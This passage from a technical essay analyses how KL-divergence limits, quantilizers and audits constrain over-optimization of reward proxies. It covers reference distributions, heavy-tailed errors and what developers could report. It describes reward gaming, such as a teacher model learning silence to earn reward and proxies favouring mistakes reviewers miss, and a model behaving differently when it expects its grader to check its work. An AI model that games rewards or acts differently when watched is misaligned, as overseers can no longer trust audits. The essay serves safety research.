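| Model fine-tuned on demonstrations | Only if the proxy did not help choose them | Some, from checking the demonstrations | Yes | Frequent on familiar tasks |
| Pretrained model | Usually | Little | Yes | Rare without a careful prompt |
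| Human demonstrators | Usually | Sometimes, from known error rates | No | Limited by human ability |
| Uniform distribution | Yes | Only if harmful options are known to be few | Yes | Almost none, for text |
| Last checkpoint before the proxy's scores | Yes | Only from an audit | Yes, if the developer kept it | Depends on earlier training |

No candidate base distribution meets all four criteria. Human demonstrators come closest on cost, because people can investigate whether k-adequacy holds, but nobody can compute the probability that a pharmacist would write a given 200-word answer.

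The pretrained model's probabilities are easy to compute, but a divergence measured from it includes many changes unrelated to the proxy. If it answers in the format of a chat assistant once in 10,000 attempts, any model that always uses that format has a divergence from it of at least log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, even if that model was never trained on a reward model. Recent pretraining data may also include text from chatbots that went through reinforcement learning, so related proxies may have influenced even the pretrained model.

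A uniform distribution seems to be the most neutral reference, and it gives a strong guarantee in a suitable setting. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. In a small share f of the states, a fault such as a broken sensor makes the observed reward wrong. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

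Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1−δ of the states qualify. Faulty states then make up at most f/(1−δ) of them, which is the 1/q bound for a quantilizer with q = 1−δ and a uniform base. The average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1−δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f. If 0.1 percent of states are faulty, this threshold is 0.97 and guarantees an average true reward of 0.94. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can get almost no true reward under the same conditions.

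The guarantee requires good states to far outnumber faulty ones, and random text does not meet that condition because nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish, which is harmless but useless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that writes 100-token answers with an average entropy of 1 nat per token has a KL divergence of about 1,050 nats from the uniform distribution. If training on a proxy added 10 nats, that figure would rise by about 1 percent.

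A uniform distribution also depends on how the designer lists the options. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a faulty one. With 100 actions, a uniform choice among actions reaches the faulty state 99 percent of the time, while a uniform choice between the two states reaches it half the time. Their general solution is to group the agent's policies by the states that supply their rewards, but they say the resulting algorithm needs too much data and computation to be practical.

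The last checkpoint before a proxy's scores entered training is the best of the six candidates for measuring how that proxy has changed a model. The proxy hasn't affected it, its probabilities are computable, and measuring from it excludes earlier changes such as learning the chat format. Some cases still need judgement. If a developer trains on reward model A and then on test suite B, the checkpoint for B has already been trained on A, so each proxy needs its own figure. If two reward models come from the same human comparisons, the safer choice is the checkpoint before either was used.

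The divergence from this checkpoint also includes the effects of every other later change to the model, such as fine-tuning on new demonstrations. A developer could estimate the proxy's share by repeating the run with random scores in place of the proxy's, though this would be expensive for a large model.

### When the reference is an imitation of people

A reference distribution can be unsafe even if it has not been optimized for the proxy. It may already behave badly because it learned from people who sometimes do. A less obvious problem arises when a developer trusts certain people, trains a model to imitate them, and measures divergence from the model instead of from the people.

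As with a quantilizer over an imperfect imitator, limiting divergence from the model may not limit divergence from the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* points out that good imitation training doesn't solve this problem. If the imitator takes a harmful action 0.5 percent of the time and people never do, the people's divergence from the imitator, which the training is meant to reduce, is only 0.005 nats. But an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has infinite divergence from the people.

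The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. The argument has three steps:

1. For any hypothesis, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the reward.
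2. Until that event, both versions fit the demonstrations equally well, so more data can't reduce the variant's weight relative to the original's. If the variant takes Δ more bits to write down, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-pursuing behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can switch to that behaviour for good at a total cost of at most Δ · log 2 nats.

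If the additional instructions take 200 bits, the switch adds at most 139 nats of divergence, no matter how long the agent then runs. Over a million answers, that averages at most 0.00014 nats per answer, which would look negligible in a training log.

More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the shortest description of an unprecedented event gets longer. But the paper proves that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

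The theorem has demanding premises. It assumes an ideal imitator, which is impossible to compute, and an agent capable enough to find a nearly optimal policy, and that policy must be bad for people. The description must also be short, because a Δ in the millions would make the bound too loose to cause concern.

An experiment in the paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. It used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Mixtral as a teacher, while an unmodified copy played the student. The teacher earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5 out of 1. Training limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation to a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. With 10 nats, this happened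 part of the time. In comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time.

The first few silences used most of the allowed divergence. After that, silence was the natural continuation and added almost none. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per word fragment was lower. The paper therefore advises developers to count the total divergence.

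A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. The paper argues that real teachers are silent like this even less often, so the trained teacher is probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned from. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data. The experiment doesn't test the claim that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, because silence was simple for reasons specific to this reward.

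A limit on the density ratio would have worked much better here. If the original model is silent throughout one conversation in 22,000, a 0.01-quantilizer can be silent throughout at most one in 220. The paper shows that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, is worse than a limit on KL divergence, because the only actions that become more likely under it are those that maximize the reward. This is true even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

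The paper's remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the probability of an action at 20, 10 and 0 percent, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as one hypothesis in the set is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person it imitates is to take an action. Any limit on KL divergence or density ratio from the imitator then also holds relative to that person. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

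### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

The other theoretical objection to KL limits applies even if the reference is a trusted person rather than an imitation of one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the proxy score as the sum of true value and error. KL limits can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential.

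The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average score. As t grows, they need less and less probability, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Each row of the table describes a policy that raises the average score by at least 10:

| Scores of the favoured outputs | Probability under the reference | New probability | KL (nats) | Density ratio |
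|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

If those scores are due to error, the true value has hardly changed, because the policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time. A developer would see a large gain in reward with almost no divergence and might conclude that training was very efficient. The developer could detect the problem by checking the density ratios. A 0.01-quantilizer could return outputs scoring above 1,000 at most once in ten million answers.

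Quantilizers have a different weakness when errors are heavy-tailed. The paper also analyses systems that keep only outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, with a threshold that rises as q shrinks. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of these outputs falls back to the reference distribution's average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores are then almost entirely due to error. A very small q would therefore bring no benefit, while the bound on cost would keep growing as 1/q.

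When the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true value, provided that true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers and scores excellent ones correctly, the highest scores can go almost entirely to mediocre answers, even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

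The tests in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggest that current reward models' scores don't have heavy tails. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on random word fragments were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring texts found some, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce them. A policy that returned the best of them 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

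The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude rare extreme scores. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a pass or fail from a test suite, can't have a heavy tail. The paper notes that its low-divergence policies are only some of the many that score well, and that training may not find them. The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably has another cause. The paper suggests that errors and true value were not independent in those experiments. For current systems, correlated errors seem the more pressing concern. Heavy tails could matter more for rewards such as trading profits, which are known to have them.

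### Auditing a trained sampler

A developer might reply that the sampler's history doesn't matter if someone has checked its behaviour. The 1/q theorem holds for any base distribution, and safety training can make a model a better base than any of its earlier checkpoints. Suppose the original model gives dangerous medical advice in 2 percent of its answers and the trained model in 0.05 percent. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the upper limit on the chance of dangerous advice is 200 percent with the original model, which rules nothing out, and 5 percent with the trained one.

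For expected cost, this reply is correct, and a modest audit can support it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 3,000 independent samples contain no failures is (1−p)^3,000. This chance drops below 5 percent when p exceeds 0.001. A clean audit of 3,000 answers therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.001. The bounds then limit the rate after selection:

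| Selection | Limit after 3,000 clean samples | Clean samples needed for a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.004 | 12,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.016 | 48,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.10 | 300,000 |
| Best-of-1,024 | None (above 1) | about 3 million |

If expert checking is the main expense, auditing the selected answers is much more efficient. Three thousand clean answers from the 0.01-quantilizer show that its failure rate is below 0.001, a hundred times lower than the bound from auditing its sampler. Producing those answers takes at least 100 times as many draws, but computation is usually cheaper than a pharmacist's time. Auditing the sampler is more useful when the developer expects to change the proxy or q, because the same audit covers every later choice.

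Neither kind of audit is good at finding rare harms. If the sampler does something dangerous once in 100,000 answers, an audit of 3,000 answers has a 97 percent chance of missing it. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the rate to one in 1,000. For a service that gives a million answers a day, that would increase the number of dangerous answers from ten a day to a thousand.

Counting failures also ignores their severity, which affects expected cost. If an ordinary failure has a cost of 1 and one answer in 100,000 has a cost of a million, the expected cost is 10. An audit that found no failures would still probably put the failure rate below 0.001.

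Harms that reviewers fail to recognize are a more serious problem, because more samples don't help. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, a clean audit of 3,000 answers shows only that the true rate is below about 0.01, and the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer rises to 1. Code with a hidden security flaw can pass review, and so can medical advice that causes harm years later.

Training on the proxy can make such harms more common. A reward model fitted to human judgements tends to reward mistakes that people overlook, and the reviewers may overlook the same ones. Suppose that before training, 1 percent of answers contain mistakes that reviewers catch and 0.1 percent contain mistakes that they miss. If training eliminates the first kind and raises the second to 2 percent, the audited failure rate drops to zero while the true rate nearly doubles.

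A trained model may also behave differently when it expects someone to check its work. In the o3 experiment, for example, whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. An audit that resembles the training environment could measure the better of the two behaviours.

The distance from the pre-proxy checkpoint is therefore still informative after a clean audit. If best-of-n training and selection account for all of the change, and the density ratio is at most 16, the rate of invisible mistakes in the example can have risen from 0.1 percent to at most 1.6 percent. Reinforcement learning provides no such limit. We can't tell from a large KL divergence whether harm has increased, but it does indicate how much room there was for changes that the reviewers could not see.

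### What a developer could report

A useful report would give the deployed system's divergence from its sampler and from the last checkpoint before training began to use the proxy's scores, and explain how the developer estimated each. It would also give the sampler's audited cost and list the proxies used to train the sampler, including any that helped to select or produce the fine-tuning data.

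The divergence from the pre-proxy checkpoint is easy to estimate for a developer who has kept that checkpoint:

1. Collect answers from the deployed system on prompts typical of its intended use.
2. Compute the log-probability of each complete answer under the sampler and under the pre-proxy checkpoint, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Average these differences and add the divergence of the deployed system from its sampler.

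For best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n can serve as the last term, which makes the result an upper estimate. The answers have to come from the deployed system, since the sampler's own answers could give too low a figure. For the model with ten ideal rounds of best-of-2 training followed by best-of-16, the report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Selection at deployment | Best-of-16, using reward model A |
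| Divergence from the sampler | At most 1.84 nats, from the formula |
| Divergence from the last checkpoint before A's scores | About 8.7 nats: 1.84 plus an average log ratio of 6.87 over 2,000 returned answers |
| Proxies that trained the sampler | Reward model A, in ten rounds of best-of-2 training |
| Audited cost of the sampler | No failures in 3,000 answers checked by pharmacists, so below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence |
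| Limit on failures after selection | 0.016 |

If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the estimate from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.3 nats. Rare outputs are a harder problem because a sample can miss them. An answer whose probability has risen from one in a billion to one in 100,000 will probably not appear among 2,000 samples, so the largest ratio in the sample can be far below the true maximum. A developer can report the sample's largest ratio only as a lower bound on that maximum.

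The probabilities must also reflect how the system generates text. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. If the developer applies the same cut-off to the pre-proxy checkpoint, some of the deployed system's answers may have zero probability under that checkpoint, which makes the estimated divergence infinite. For a model that reasons before it answers, the simplest method is to include the reasoning in the calculation. The result is an upper bound on the divergence of the answers alone, by the data-processing inequality.

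In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) publish figures that come close to this. They trained a small Qwen3 reasoning model on mathematics in six successive rounds. In each round, they trained a teacher aggressively on a fixed set of answers, then trained a student on the teacher's signals while keeping the student close to the previous model. They report every teacher's and student's divergence from the starting model, estimated from log-probabilities on newly sampled text. The students' divergence grew from 0.010 after one round to 0.073 after six, while the average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 67.9 before training to 80.6.

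These divergences are averages per token, and 0.073 nats per token adds up to 1,460 nats over a 20,000-token solution. The starting model was a finished reasoning model that may already have been trained on similar answer checks, so the figures cover the six new rounds but may leave out earlier optimization against this kind of proxy.

Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce the divergence as well as measure it, and their results show that much of it was unnecessary. The first teacher scored 73.8 in mathematics at a divergence of 0.041 from the original model. The third-round student scored higher, 76.4, at a slightly lower divergence of 0.037.
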